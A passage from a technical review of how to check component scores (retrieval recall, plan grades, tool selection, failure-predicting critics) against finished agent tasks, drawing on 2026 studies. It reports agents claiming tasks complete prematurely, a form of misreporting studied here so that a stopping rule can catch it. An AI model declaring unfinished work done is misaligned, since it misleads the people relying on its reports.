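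Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) went further in *AgentIR* by adapting the retriever to the agent. Agents usually write out their reasoning before each search, and the AgentIR retriever takes that reasoning as input along with the query. With the open agent Tongyi-DeepResearch, accuracy on the same benchmark was 34.0% with BM25, 50.7% with Qwen3-Embed-8B and 66.3% with AgentIR, which is half the size of the Qwen retriever. With an untrained version of the retriever, accuracy was 48.7%. Adding the reasoning alone raised it to 55.5%, training on agents' searches alone raised it to 59.4%, and doing both raised it to 66.3%.

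In the same experiments, one retriever with a query rewriter fell below BM25 with two of the three agents, although it had done well on tests of difficult single searches. The rewriter had no access to the agent's reasoning and sometimes misinterpreted the query, for instance by taking "backroom studio" as the name of a company. All three agents also did slightly better with ReasonIR-8B than with Qwen3-Embed-8B, by 0.3 to 2.1 points, although ReasonIR-8B's nDCG in the table above is 3.5 points lower. These differences are small enough that the two retrievers may be equally good for these agents, but the higher nDCG clearly didn't predict a better result.

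### Counting the facts an answer needs

In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested 15 retrieval set-ups in each of the report-writing systems they studied. Assessors had listed the facts that a good report should contain. The team scored each set-up by the listed facts in its results, with less credit for a fact that a higher-ranked document already supplied. They scored each report by the share of listed facts it contained with a proper citation.

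For a system that searches once and then writes, the correlation between the two scores across the retrievers was 0.81. It was 0.49 for the same system with three searches, 0.46 for one that writes ten queries at the start, and 0.29 for one that repeatedly looks for gaps and searches again. With only 15 retrievers, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.5, so the last three figures are weak evidence of any relationship. In the system that searches for gaps, reports contained 49% of the needed facts both with BM25 alone and with one of the strongest combinations.

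More searches don't always weaken the link between retrieval scores and final answers. On a second collection, with shorter questions, the correlation was 0.87 for the system with ten queries. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the extra queries mostly reworded these simple questions instead of looking for different information.

Counting facts worked better than counting relevant documents when the team compared results question by question. On the report-writing tasks, results in the single-search system had a correlation of 0.56 with fact counts and 0.14 with relevance. But ordinary relevance scores did about as well as fact counts in that system when the team used averages to choose between retrievers.

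### Keyword search in a capable agent

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, asked whether BM25 had performed badly on BrowseComp-Plus because of how others had set it up. Their agent, Pi-Serini, stores up to 1,000 results per search and shows the model the first five excerpts, after which the model can browse further down the list or open a document. GPT-5 with BM25 reached 74.6% in this agent, compared with 58.3% in the original set-up with BM25 and 73.0% in the original set-up with Qwen3-Embed-8B. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1% in Pi-Serini. Hsu and colleagues regraded the original runs, so their figures for those runs differ slightly from those in the table.

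Part of the gain came from two BM25 settings, which control how much repeated words count and how strongly the method corrects for a document's length. The usual values suit short passages, but these documents average about 5,000 words. On a sample of 100 questions, changing only these settings raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. Here better retrieval led to better answers, as the share of evidence documents among the results also rose from 84.6% to 95.7%.

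Hsu and colleagues conclude that a well-configured keyword retriever can be enough for a capable agent on this benchmark. Their result shows that the original comparison understated how well BM25 can perform, but not that BM25 is as good as a meaning-based retriever. Pi-Serini also changed the tools, the number of results and the stopping rule, and nobody has yet reported how well Qwen3-Embed-8B performs inside the same agent.

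The experiment also shows that recall can rise well above the share of evidence the model sees. When the team increased the number of stored results from 5 to 1,000, the share of all evidence documents that appeared in those results rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the model never saw excerpts from more than 74.7% of the evidence documents.

### What reconciles the results

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how much the retrievers differ in recall. Overall accuracy is still *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*, where *r* is recall and *a* and *b* are the model's accuracy with and without the needed passage. Hard distractors lowered *a* by 5 to 9 points when *r* stayed the same. If recall is 70%, *a* is 80% and *b* is 10%, a 9-point fall in *a* cancels a gain of about 10 points in recall. The recall gain in *BrowseComp-Plus* was larger than that. Over a whole run, GPT-5 found 79.0% of the evidence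 documents with the stronger retriever and 61.7% with BM25. Distractors are more likely to determine which of two good retrievers leads to more accurate answers when their recall is similar, as in the invented handbook example.

A retriever's score on the original question can poorly predict how useful it is to an agent, because the agent can search repeatedly. BM25 put 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top five when it searched with the original question, but GPT-5 found 61.7% of them with BM25 by trying about 23 different searches. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same change on questions from several fields. BM25 ranked poorly in single searches but became competitive inside an agent, because follow-up queries were more likely to use the same words as the documents.

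Recall over the whole run predicts accuracy better, provided that the model receives everything the retriever finds. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-4.1 with BM25 found 16.4% of the evidence and answered 14.6% of the questions correctly. With the stronger retriever, it found 36.9% and answered 35.4% correctly. In Pi-Serini, the model receives only part of the results, and recall no longer predicts accuracy. The stored results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each contained about 94% of the evidence, but the models' accuracy was 54.8% and 83.1%, respectively. Recall over a run also depends on the searches that the agent writes, so it measures the agent and retriever together.

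Some studies also compare systems that differ in much more than their retrievers. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark of questions about the files on personal computers, reports that systems with strong retrieval answered between 22.7% and 33.6% of questions correctly, far below the best agent's 55.9%. These results show that developers can't use retrieval scores to choose between whole systems. Better retrieval may still help, since the systems also use different models and scaffolds.

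### Checking a score for one system

A developer can run a small experiment to test whether a retrieval score is a safe substitute for final answers in a particular system. The experiment can follow the design used by Zhao and colleagues, who put each retriever into the same agent, with identical prompts, passage counts and search limits, and ran 175 questions through to a final answer.

1. Choose several retrievers and keep everything else in the system the same. Tune each one for the documents in use, since poor settings can hide a good retriever.
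2. Run every version to the final answer on the same questions, more than once if the answers vary. For an agent, do this with a fixed number of searches and again with the agent free to decide when to stop. The first shows the retriever's effect more directly, and the second shows whether the agent can make up for a weak one.
3. Compute the retrieval score for the original question and for everything the model saw during the run.
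4. Compare the ranking of the retrievers by each score with their ranking by correct answers.

Checking a retrieval metric against final answers requires comparing retrievers. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, points out that within a single system, a metric could correlate with answer quality just because it is higher for easy questions. Such a metric would give every retriever the same score. He recommends testing at least two systems, and one good method is to compute the correlation across systems for each question and then average. The correlation also depends on how the score is calculated. In his test of a telecoms company's assistant, recall had a correlation of 0.35 with human ratings when he counted the words of the needed text that the retriever returned, but only 0.05 when he counted any text from the right document.

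Agreement between retrieval scores and answer accuracy is weak evidence when only a few retrievers are compared. If the two measures were unrelated, three retrievers would still rank in the same order on both one time in six, and five would do so one time in 120. The size of the quality differences between retrievers also matters, because a score may reliably separate BM25 from a much better retriever and still be useless for choosing between two good ones.

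The result should state the conditions it covers, as in "for handbook questions, with one search and five passages, a gain of 10 points in recall has always meant more correct answers". Under those conditions, the developer can screen new retrievers by recall and run the full system only with the ones that score best. The developer has to repeat the check after changing the language model, the number of passages or the number of searches.

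## Checking planning and tool-selection scores against finished tasks

Planners are harder to score than retrievers because most tasks have more than one good plan. Researchers usually ask a language model to grade a plan, or compare it with a human-written one. Neither score has predicted well whether the agent finishes the task.

### Plan grades and task success

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared four planning patterns, each with its own control code:

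- *predefined*, in which the agent writes a full plan and follows it without changes;
- *sequential*, in which it revises the remaining steps after each result;
- *hierarchical*, in which it splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers;
- *search*, in which it writes up to four rival plans and tries each one from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best run.

In a fifth arrangement, a general-purpose loop received the agent's plan as text, but nothing made the loop follow it.

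A separate language model graded the written plans from 0 to 3, based on whether they covered the goal, used suitable tools and avoided needless steps. It had no information about what happened after planning. The table gives the results for two open models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation with a set of 134 household tasks, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine.

| Pattern | DeepSeek-V4: plan grade | DeepSeek-V4: success | Qwen3.6: plan grade | Qwen3.6: success |
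|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2.84 | 0.64 | 2.66 | 0.68 |
| Plan passed on as text | 2.84 | 0.48 | 2.76 | 0.54 |
| Predefined | 2.75 | 0.55 | 2.44 | 0.56 |
| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 0.85 | 2.82 | 0.74 |
| Search | 2.53 | 0.91 | 1.94 | 0.79 |

Search had the lowest grade and the highest success rate with both models. With DeepSeek-V4, two arrangements had the same grade, 2.84, but success rates 16 points apart. The grades were also weak predictors of success on individual tasks. Within each pattern, the correlation between a plan's grade and success on that task was no stronger than 0.181.

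This is good evidence against the grade, but weaker evidence that plan quality doesn't matter. Most of the averages lie between 2.4 and 2.84 out of 3, so the judge hardly distinguished between the plans, and that alone would keep the correlations low. The grading instructions also penalise redundant steps, which probably lowers the scores of search plans because they list several routes to the same goal.

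### Forced dispatch

Normally the model decides which pattern to use, so a failure could come from a poor choice or from poor execution. Oota and colleagues separate the two with forced dispatch, which means running every pattern on every task regardless of what the model would have chosen. Let m(i, p) be 1 if pattern p solves task i and 0 if it doesn't. With N tasks, the success rate of always using pattern p is

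S(p) = (1/N) Σ m(i, p),

and the success rate of a perfect chooser is

C = (1/N) Σ maxₚ m(i, p).

Choosing a pattern for each task could add at most the gap between C and the best S(p). The researchers can also score any method of choosing by looking up its choices in the grid of results, without running the agent again.

With DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, always using search solved 91.8% of tasks over three sets of runs, and choosing the best pattern for each task would have solved 95.3%. The model's own choices solved 72.1%, so its poor choices lowered its score by about 20 points compared with always using search. Randomly reassigning those choices among the tasks, while using each pattern as often as the model did, would have solved 74.5%. The model's choices therefore contained no useful information about which task needed which pattern. The same was true of all ten pairs of model and benchmark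 tested this way, since none beat the shuffled version by more than chance could explain.

Execution mattered too. When the general-purpose loop received the plan as text, it solved 48.0% of tasks. DeepSeek-V4 had written sequential plans for at least 107 of the 134 tasks in each of those runs, and the sequential control code solved 63.3% when used on every task. Most of that 15-point difference probably comes from how the agent carried out its plans. The loop completed the planned steps in order in only 27% of runs, and never did so for plans of eight steps or more. (These judgements are uncertain. Two people who checked 100 runs agreed on only 71 of them.)

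A perfect chooser's score can overstate the value of choosing between patterns, because it gives the agent four attempts at each task. With a third model, Gemma 4, the best single pattern solved 60.0% of the tasks and a perfect chooser would have solved 84.1%. Running the best pattern three times and counting any success gave 81.3%, so retrying alone could provide almost all of the apparent benefit of choosing.

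### How much of search's lead comes from extra attempts

Search has a similar advantage because it tried about 3.3 plans per task on ALFWorld. Oota and colleagues tested whether this explained its lead by running a plain agent with no plan three times per task and having the same judge pick the best run. With DeepSeek-V4, the plain agent's success rate rose from 44.0% for a single run to 52.6% for the judge's pick. Counting a task as solved if any of the three runs succeeded raised the rate to 60.0%. Search solved 91.8%, so extra attempts explain little of its lead over the plain agent.

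They may explain search's lead over the hierarchical pattern, which solved 84.0% of the tasks in a single attempt. A fairer test would run the hierarchical pattern three times and let the judge choose. Oota and colleagues report that three hierarchical attempts reach 96.3% if a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, but their table gives the same figure for two attempts at search, so one of the two may be an error. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, search solved 40.0%, slightly less than the 41.0% solved by three plain runs with the judge.

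### The same plans with different executors

Giving an agent good plans tests whether planning causes most of its failures. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, did this on 104 tasks on live websites. They gave an agent running on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, plans based on the steps that human experts had marked as essential. The agent succeeded only 36.4% of the time. It often repeated actions that had already failed, and 34% of its actions changed nothing on the page. A stronger model would presumably waste fewer actions, but with this agent even a perfect planner would have left most tasks unfinished.

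Aghzal and colleagues also scored the agent's own plans by the share of steps that had a counterpart in the human expert's plan. When the agent got stuck and wrote a new plan, this share fell from 70.6% to 65.0% for plans in ordinary language, yet the agent completed more subgoals and tasks. By then it had seen how the website worked, so its new plan could fit the site better while looking less like the expert's. The second attempt would also have helped even without a better plan.

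Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, paired three planners with three executors on 158 web tasks. They chose these tasks because an agent without a planner had failed each one in all 25 attempts. Each entry is the percentage of tasks that a planner-executor pair solved at least once in five runs, with the plan written as a numbered list.

| Planner | Executor: GPT-4.1 mini | Executor: Qwen 2.5-VL | Executor: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
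|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 5.4 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 3.2 | 5.7 |

Gemini was the best planner when GPT-4.1 mini executed the plans and the worst when Gemini executed them itself. The best plan format also depended on the executor. With Qwen as executor, checklists beat numbered lists for all three planners, while with Gemini as executor, numbered lists were better for two of the three. The counts are small (10.7% is 17 tasks and 5.7% is nine), so the exact ranking could easily change. But the results are consistent with the larger reversals that Jiang and colleagues found between planners and executors, and scoring the plan alone can't capture an effect that depends on the executor. Adding a planner also doesn't always help. In one factorial experiment, described later, planning's average contribution was negative.

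### Four events between a tool and a finished task

Tool selection looks easier to score, because there is often one tool that the agent plainly needs. Suppose the company's assistant now has 500 tools, too many to describe to the language model at once. A retriever searches the descriptions and the scaffold passes on a shortlist. The right tool then helps only if four things happen:

1. The retriever finds it.
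2. The scaffold shows it to the model.
3. The model chooses it.
4. The model uses it successfully, with the right inputs, and makes proper use of the result.

The retriever might rank the leave-balance tool seventh when the scaffold shows only five. The model might see it and choose the similarly named leave-policy tool, or choose correctly and ask for last year's balance. If the task is impossible without the tool, the chance of success is

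P(shown) × P(chosen, if shown) × P(used successfully, if chosen).

The second and third factors each cover only the requests that reached that stage, so a change to the shortlist can raise either factor just by changing which requests it counts.

Zhang and Chang describe a case of this in BoR, a method that adapts its shortlist of tools to each request. When the list included the right tool, the model chose it 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a fixed list of five tools. But end-to-end accuracy was 71.7% with the adaptive list and 73.3% with the fixed one. If an answer counts as correct only when the right tool was listed and the model chose it, dividing end-to-end accuracy by the selection rate gives the share of requests for which the right tool was on the list.

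| Per 1,000 requests | Fixed list | Adaptive list |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool on the list | 842 | 770 |
| Right tool on the list and chosen | 733 | 717 |
| Choice accuracy when on the list | 87.1% | 93.1% |

The adaptive list left out the right tool more often, and those requests were no longer counted in choice accuracy. The model may not have become better at choosing. Suppose it makes the same choices with both lists, but the adaptive list leaves out the right tool for 72 requests where the other list included it. If the model had chosen wrongly in 56 of those and correctly in 16, it would now have 717 correct choices out of 770, or 93.1%. To find out whether the model really chose better, a developer would compare the two lists on the requests where both include the right tool.

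Component scores and answer accuracy can also disagree after the model has chosen its tool. SchemaRouter, another system in Zhang and Chang's review, selects fields, the named items of data that a tool takes or returns. A setting that kept as few fields as possible had a higher field F1 than the alternative (0.75 against 0.59) but gave fewer correct answers (56% against 71%). Both settings selected the same tools. F1 combines the precision P and recall R of the selected fields as 2PR/(P + R). If a question needs four fields, selecting three of them and nothing else gives an F1 of 0.86, while selecting all four along with six useless ones gives 0.57, even though only the second selection contains everything the model needs to answer. SchemaRouter's figures fit this pattern, but they don't prove that missing fields caused the wrong answers.

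Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, measured several of these events in the same runs. Their agents attempted 258 tasks involving photographs, documents and screenshots, and had to search 511 tools for the ones they needed. The three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the expected tools and called 81% to 83%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus had almost the same tool recall, but Sonnet completed 33.7% of the tasks and Opus 48.8%. In 53% of Opus's failures, it had followed the right steps but misread something in an image, a mistake that tool recall can't detect.

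### When better tool retrieval helps

In other experiments, better tool retrieval did go with more finished tasks. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, replaced the hand-picked tools in the ToolBench benchmark with those a retriever returned, and GPT-3.5's pass rate on one part of the benchmark fell from 62.0% to 50.6%. They then trained several retrievers on more than 200,000 examples, which improved both the retrieval scores and the pass rates of the two language models that used the retrievers. Both language models are now old, and the gain may be smaller with unfamiliar tools because some of the training examples came from ToolBench itself.

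HYSET, a tool retriever in Zhang and Chang's review, also improved on both measures. Compared with a rival trained on the same feedback, it raised recall in the top five from 83.1% to 84.8% and the rate of tasks judged complete from 66.9% to 69.7%. Completeness, the share of requests for which the top five include every needed tool, rose more, from 70.9% to 77.6%. Completeness may be more useful than recall for tasks that need several tools, since one missing tool can stop the agent. But removing feedback from executed tasks in HYSET cut the completion rate by 6.5% of its value and completeness by only 0.7%, so most of the drop in completion rate must have come from something completeness doesn't measure.

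These results are compatible with Ma and colleagues' for the same reason that a large gain in passage recall usually outweighs the harm from distractors. On Shi and colleagues' benchmark, every retriever they first tested missed about half of the needed tools or more, and their agents got only one shortlist, so a better one could help a lot. The strong models in MM-ToolSandBox could search again and already found almost 90% of the tools. When Ma and colleagues merged the 511 tools into as few as 30 larger ones with the same functions, success rates showed no clear trend, which also suggests that finding tools wasn't the main obstacle. A weaker model, GLM 4.6V, found only 70.4% of the expected tools and completed 19.0% of the tasks, and it might well benefit from better retrieval.

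### Checks that reveal a mismatch

A developer can catch a reversal like BoR's by logging all four events for every request and dividing each count by the total number of requests. The labels need checking too. TabAgent, also in Zhang and Chang's review, treats the tools used in successful reference runs as the correct ones. Another tool may have worked equally well, but choosing it would still count as an error in the selection score.

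Many published comparisons of ways to select or shortlist tools and similar items don't measure the outcome of the whole task. Of the 37 that Zhang and Chang examined, only 11 ran the changed agent and measured that outcome. Zhang and Chang chose which comparisons to review, so the proportion elsewhere may differ. One of the others graded complete plans for correct function names and inputs without running tools along the way. Another recorded whether the agent had loaded the right skill (a packaged set of instructions), which doesn't show whether the agent then completed the task.

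The log should also record whether the agent's choice took effect. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on small interface tasks and grades only the final, saved state. In one task, the agent must filter a table of invoices by payment status and currency. An agent that selects both filters correctly but never clicks "Apply" fails.

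## Judging a critic by what its interventions change

Some critics watch an agent while it works and intervene when they predict that the run will fail. Developers usually judge such a critic by how well it predicts failure. That is a component score, like recall or a plan grade, and it doesn't measure what the agent does after the interruption.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the scaffold intervened in one of two ways. "Rollback" undid the agent's last action and let it try again, while "append" kept the action and added a warning that the task might fail. The scaffold could intervene up to three times per run.

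The critic's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) on new tasks was 0.94. This is the probability that the critic gives a higher failure score to a random example from a failed run than to a random example from a successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The team then ran three agents on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several articles. The last two columns give the percentage of questions answered correctly.

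| Agent | Critic's AUROC | Without the critic | With the critic and rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.966 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.982 | 57.0 | 53.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.897 | 64.0 | 38.0 |

MiniMax lost 26 points and GLM lost none. The critic was somewhat less accurate for MiniMax, but 0.897 would still be a good benchmark score.

The harm came from interrupting agents that were already right. In every HotPotQA run that the critic spoiled, the agent had the correct answer within its first two steps. One agent immediately identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but it began searching after the critic objected. The search triggered further objections, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

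A critic can also get a high AUROC largely by recognising hard tasks. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues studied 147,002 runs of coding agents in *Continue or Restart?* (2026) and compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. After the first 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), several kinds of predictor scored about 0.50 on these comparisons, no better than guessing. Vasudev and colleagues' figure of 0.94 pools examples from 21 test tasks, so it doesn't show whether their critic can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

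### Recoveries and disruptions

To measure what a critic changes, a developer can run the same N tasks with and without it and count four outcomes.

| | Succeeds with the critic | Fails with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the critic | C (recoveries) | A |
| Succeeds without the critic | D | B (disruptions) |

The number of successes changes by C − B. Let p be the failure rate without the critic. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. There are pN failures, so C = r·pN, and (1 − p)N successes, so B = d·(1 − p)N. Subtracting and dividing by N gives

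change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

The critic helps when this is positive, which means when p is greater than d/(r + d), the break-even failure rate.

Vasudev and colleagues estimated these rates for Qwen-3-8B in a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, the household simulation from the planning experiments. They found p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The formula gives

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045,

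a gain of about 4.5 points. The break-even failure rate is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The critic spoils more than half of the successes it meets, but there are so few of them that the recoveries outnumber the disruptions.

If an agent fails only 40% of the time and r and d stay the same, the change is 0.40 × 0.12 − 0.60 × 0.56 = −0.288, a loss of about 29 percentage points with the same critic.

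This second case is hypothetical because r and d would probably change too. Both rates depend on the agent and the tasks, and both include changes that happen by chance. On HotPotQA, Qwen answered 57% of the questions correctly in a typical run and 68% in at least one of two runs. A second run without a critic would therefore seem to recover 11 of every 100 questions and disrupt another 11, which gives r = 26%, d = 19% and no net change. Running the agent twice without the critic shows how many of the apparent recoveries and disruptions would have happened anyway.

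### What a 50-task pilot can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment and using the critic only if the failure rate exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin. They predicted a gain from their ALFWorld pilot and found one on the full set of 202 tasks.

The estimates behind that prediction were imprecise. The published percentages are consistent with 150 pairs of runs (three per task), with 16 recoveries among 134 failures and 9 disruptions among 16 successes. With 16 successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. At 80%, the break-even rate would be 87%, just below the observed 89%. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23% of the time. Repeated runs of the same task also tend to have the same outcome, so these figures understate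 the uncertainty.

The pilot overestimated the effect. On the full set, Qwen failed 94.2% of the time without the critic. At that failure rate, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points using the pilot's r and d. Rollback gained 1.1 or 2.1 points, depending on whether the team had recalibrated the critic's probabilities. The best of the four settings gained 2.8 points (p = 0.014, before any correction for testing four settings).

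Estimating d to within 10 points takes about 100 baseline successes, or roughly 900 runs for an agent that succeeds 11% of the time. But a developer who only wants to know whether the critic helps needs just the difference between C and B, and a small pilot can reveal a large loss. With an effect like the one on MiniMax, 50 tasks would produce about 13 more disruptions than recoveries. Vasudev and colleagues also see avoiding such losses as the pilot's main use.

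Pilot results on one kind of task do little to predict results on another. Allowing interventions only after the fifth step reduced the loss they caused Qwen on HotPotQA from 6 points to 4, but the same rule removed the gain from both kinds of intervention on ALFWorld.

### Risk of failure and the value of help

Predicting failures perfectly would not have helped these agents much. If the critic had intervened only in HotPotQA runs that were going to fail, d would have been zero and the gain would have been p·r. Vasudev and colleagues put this maximum gain at 4.0 to 7.7 points for the three agents. Running each agent twice and always picking the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points.

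A failure score also can't identify which runs an intervention would rescue. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this in ALFWorld by replaying runs up to a chosen step and then trying each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Handing over carried a penalty, so quitting was better when the expert would fail too. Among the situations with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, but a rule that uses only the failure score treats these situations alike.

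The team then trained the same kind of predictor on the same information, but to predict how well a handover would turn out. The average shortfall from the best available option fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success is worth about 1. That test used an ideal expert. In another test, on 300 new tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took over when called. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over less often than one triggered by predicted failure (35% of runs versus 48%) and succeeded more often (45% versus 37%). The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only available intervention was to have the same model check its answer.

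### The trigger and the response

A critic combines a trigger rule, which decides when to intervene, with a response, such as a warning or a restart. Zhang and Chang show how to divide the effect of changing both. Let μ(t, a) be the average outcome with trigger rule t and response a, and let 0 mark the old version and 1 the new one. Then

μ(t₁, a₁) − μ(t₀, a₀) = [μ(t₁, a₁) − μ(t₀, a₁)] + [μ(t₀, a₁) − μ(t₀, a₀)].

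The first bracket is the effect of the new trigger with the new response in place. The second is the effect of the new response with the old trigger. The equation holds because the intermediate condition, μ(t₀, a₁), appears in both brackets and cancels. Here is an invented example with success rates.

| | Old response | New response |
|---|---|---|
| Old trigger | 50% | 58% |
| New trigger | 51% | 62% |

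The whole change is worth 12 points. The path through the top right cell attributes 8 points to the response and 4 to the trigger, while the path through the bottom left cell attributes 11 to the response and 1 to the trigger. As in Huang's memory experiment, the two parts interact, so the split depends on the order in which they are changed.

If the old system never intervenes, changing its response has no effect, so the second bracket is zero and the trigger gets all the credit, even if intervening at random would have worked equally well. To measure a trigger's value, a developer has to compare it with another trigger that leads to the same response. If the developer wants to know how well the trigger chooses which runs to intervene in, both triggers also have to intervene equally often.

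Vasudev and colleagues made such a comparison with Qwen on HotPotQA. The success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% when following the critic, and 49% when rolling back at random as often as the critic did. The critic's accuracy therefore added at most about 2 points in this test, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why the gains in *Outcome Monitors* cannot be subtracted

The three comparisons already described from *Outcome Monitors*, the study of tools that fail silently, seem to offer a similar breakdown.

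| What changed | Runs per condition | Completed before the change | Completed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added the monitor and its receipts | 320 | 35 | 90 |
| Added a list of recovery tools to the warnings | 114 | 30 | 43 |
| Moved warnings from a later result to the suspect one | 114 | 32 | 33 |

The first row shows a gain of 17.2 points, from 62 recoveries among 285 failures and 7 disruptions among 35 successes. So r is 22%, d is 20%, and the break-even failure rate is 48%, far below the actual 89%. In 114 pairs of runs where the tools had no faults, the monitor's occasional false alarms were followed by five recoveries and five disruptions. The monitor's benefit therefore depends on how often tools fail.

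The second row shows a gain of 11.4 points from the response. Warnings without the list did no better than no warnings (30 completions against 29). The remaining 5.8 points of the 17.2 can't simply be credited to the monitor's skill at detecting faults.

The subtraction is invalid because the two comparisons share no intermediate condition. The first used 80 workflows and four models, while the second used 57 other workflows and two of those models. In the first, warnings appeared only when the monitor detected a fault. In the second, a general warning followed every tool result, about 550 to 620 times per model, whereas the monitor's own trigger produced 80 to 91 warnings on the same workflows. A list of recovery tools could help more or less when it appears that often, so the 11.4 points are not a portion of the 17.2.

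The third row does compare two triggers with the same response. The test found no timing effect, but by the paper's own estimate it could reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more. Another experiment replaced the monitor with a simpler one that checked only the format of results. There were 21 completions out of 80 with the simpler monitor, compared with 25 with the full monitor, a difference well within chance. But the simpler monitor also gave more warnings and listed fewer recovery tools, so this comparison changed both the trigger and the response.

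### Two ways to restart after the same alarm

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests the response more cleanly. Its critic watches a coding agent and stops runs that it predicts will fail. The agent then starts again with a fresh budget, either from nothing (a cold restart) or with access to the stopped run's code edits (RestartSmart). RestartSmart presents the edits as unverified work that the agent can inspect, apply or discard, and it leaves out the old conversation so that the agent doesn't repeat the same reasoning.

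The team tested both methods on 100 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs per problem. They allowed the critic to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Without a critic, the Qwen3.6-27B agent succeeded in 333 of 500 runs. The critic stopped 194 runs. These counts match the reported percentages.

| | Cold restart | RestartSmart |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries among 114 stopped runs that would have failed | 23 | 33 |
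| Disruptions among 80 stopped runs that would have succeeded | 22 | 7 |
| Net change in successes | +1 | +26 |
| Overall success rate (66.6% without the critic) | 66.8% | 71.8% |

The alarms were identical, so the 5-point difference comes from the response to them. More than half of it comes from avoiding disruptions. When the critic stopped a good run by mistake, the saved edits usually let the agent finish the task anyway.

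RestartSmart's gain over no intervention had a 95% interval of 2.8 to 7.6 points. RestartSmart also beat no intervention with two other models, by 3.0 to 4.0 points, but its advantage over a cold restart was too small to be clear for either model alone. It used 43.8% more tokens than a single run, compared with 18.2% more for cold restarts, partly because it lets the stopped run finish its current edits. The experiment doesn't show how much the critic's judgement contributed, because no test combined the same restarts with random alarms or a simple limit on steps.

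Restarting looks worse when the new attempt has to share the original budget. Srinivasan and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate cold restarts under a fixed token limit. Restarting runs that were predicted to fail solved up to 2.0 points more tasks than restarting the same share at random, almost entirely because the predictor stopped fewer runs on easy tasks. But leaving the agent alone solved more tasks at a lower cost than either kind of restart in 216 of 224 settings, so a trigger can beat a random one and still be worse than no intervention. The simulations did not include restarts that keep the agent's edits.

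### A stricter rule for stopping

A critic can also decide when an agent may declare its task finished. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes Evidence-Carrying Termination, a rule that accepts an agent's claim of completion only if it includes a certificate linking each required part of the answer to a recorded tool result. An ordinary program checks that each result exists, came from a successful tool call, and concerns the right item and dates. It then recalculates the answer. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

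Liu compared the rule with a controller built around an existing critic, using 22 artificial tasks. Each task began three times from a finished state and three times from an unfinished one. From the unfinished state, the old controller stopped too early in 40 of 66 runs and the new rule in none. Over 132 runs each, the agent reached a supported answer 97 times with the new rule and 92 times with the old controller, a difference of 3.8 percentage points (95% interval 0 to 9.1). Liu had decided in advance to accept the rule if it lowered completion by less than 10 points, and it passed that test. This supports the claim that the rule doesn't greatly reduce completion, but doesn't establish that it increases completion.

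Neither method kept an agent working when the task was already finished, so the totals imply that all the differences arose in the 66 unfinished cases. In those cases, the old controller led to 26 supported answers and 40 premature ones, while the new rule led to 31 supported answers and 35 runs that ended without a supported answer. Most of the prevented mistakes became unfinished tasks, which is an improvement if a false "complete" is worse than no answer. The same accounting applies to guards that block harmful actions.

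A language model that read the whole record before deciding was a weaker safeguard in the same test. It cut premature stops to 18 but rejected 21 of the 66 finished tasks, and supported answers fell to 64 of 132.

The new rule added about 0.9 turns and 4,650 tokens per run. It also requires someone to specify in advance what a complete answer must contain, and the certificate can't show that the tool results are true. Liu tested the rule with simulated tools and one language model, on tasks such as lookups and totals that a program can recalculate exactly.

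## Dividing credit by removing, replacing and combining components

A developer can find out what a critic changes by running the system with and without it. The same comparison works for any component, but a system with several components allows several comparisons, and they can give very different numbers.

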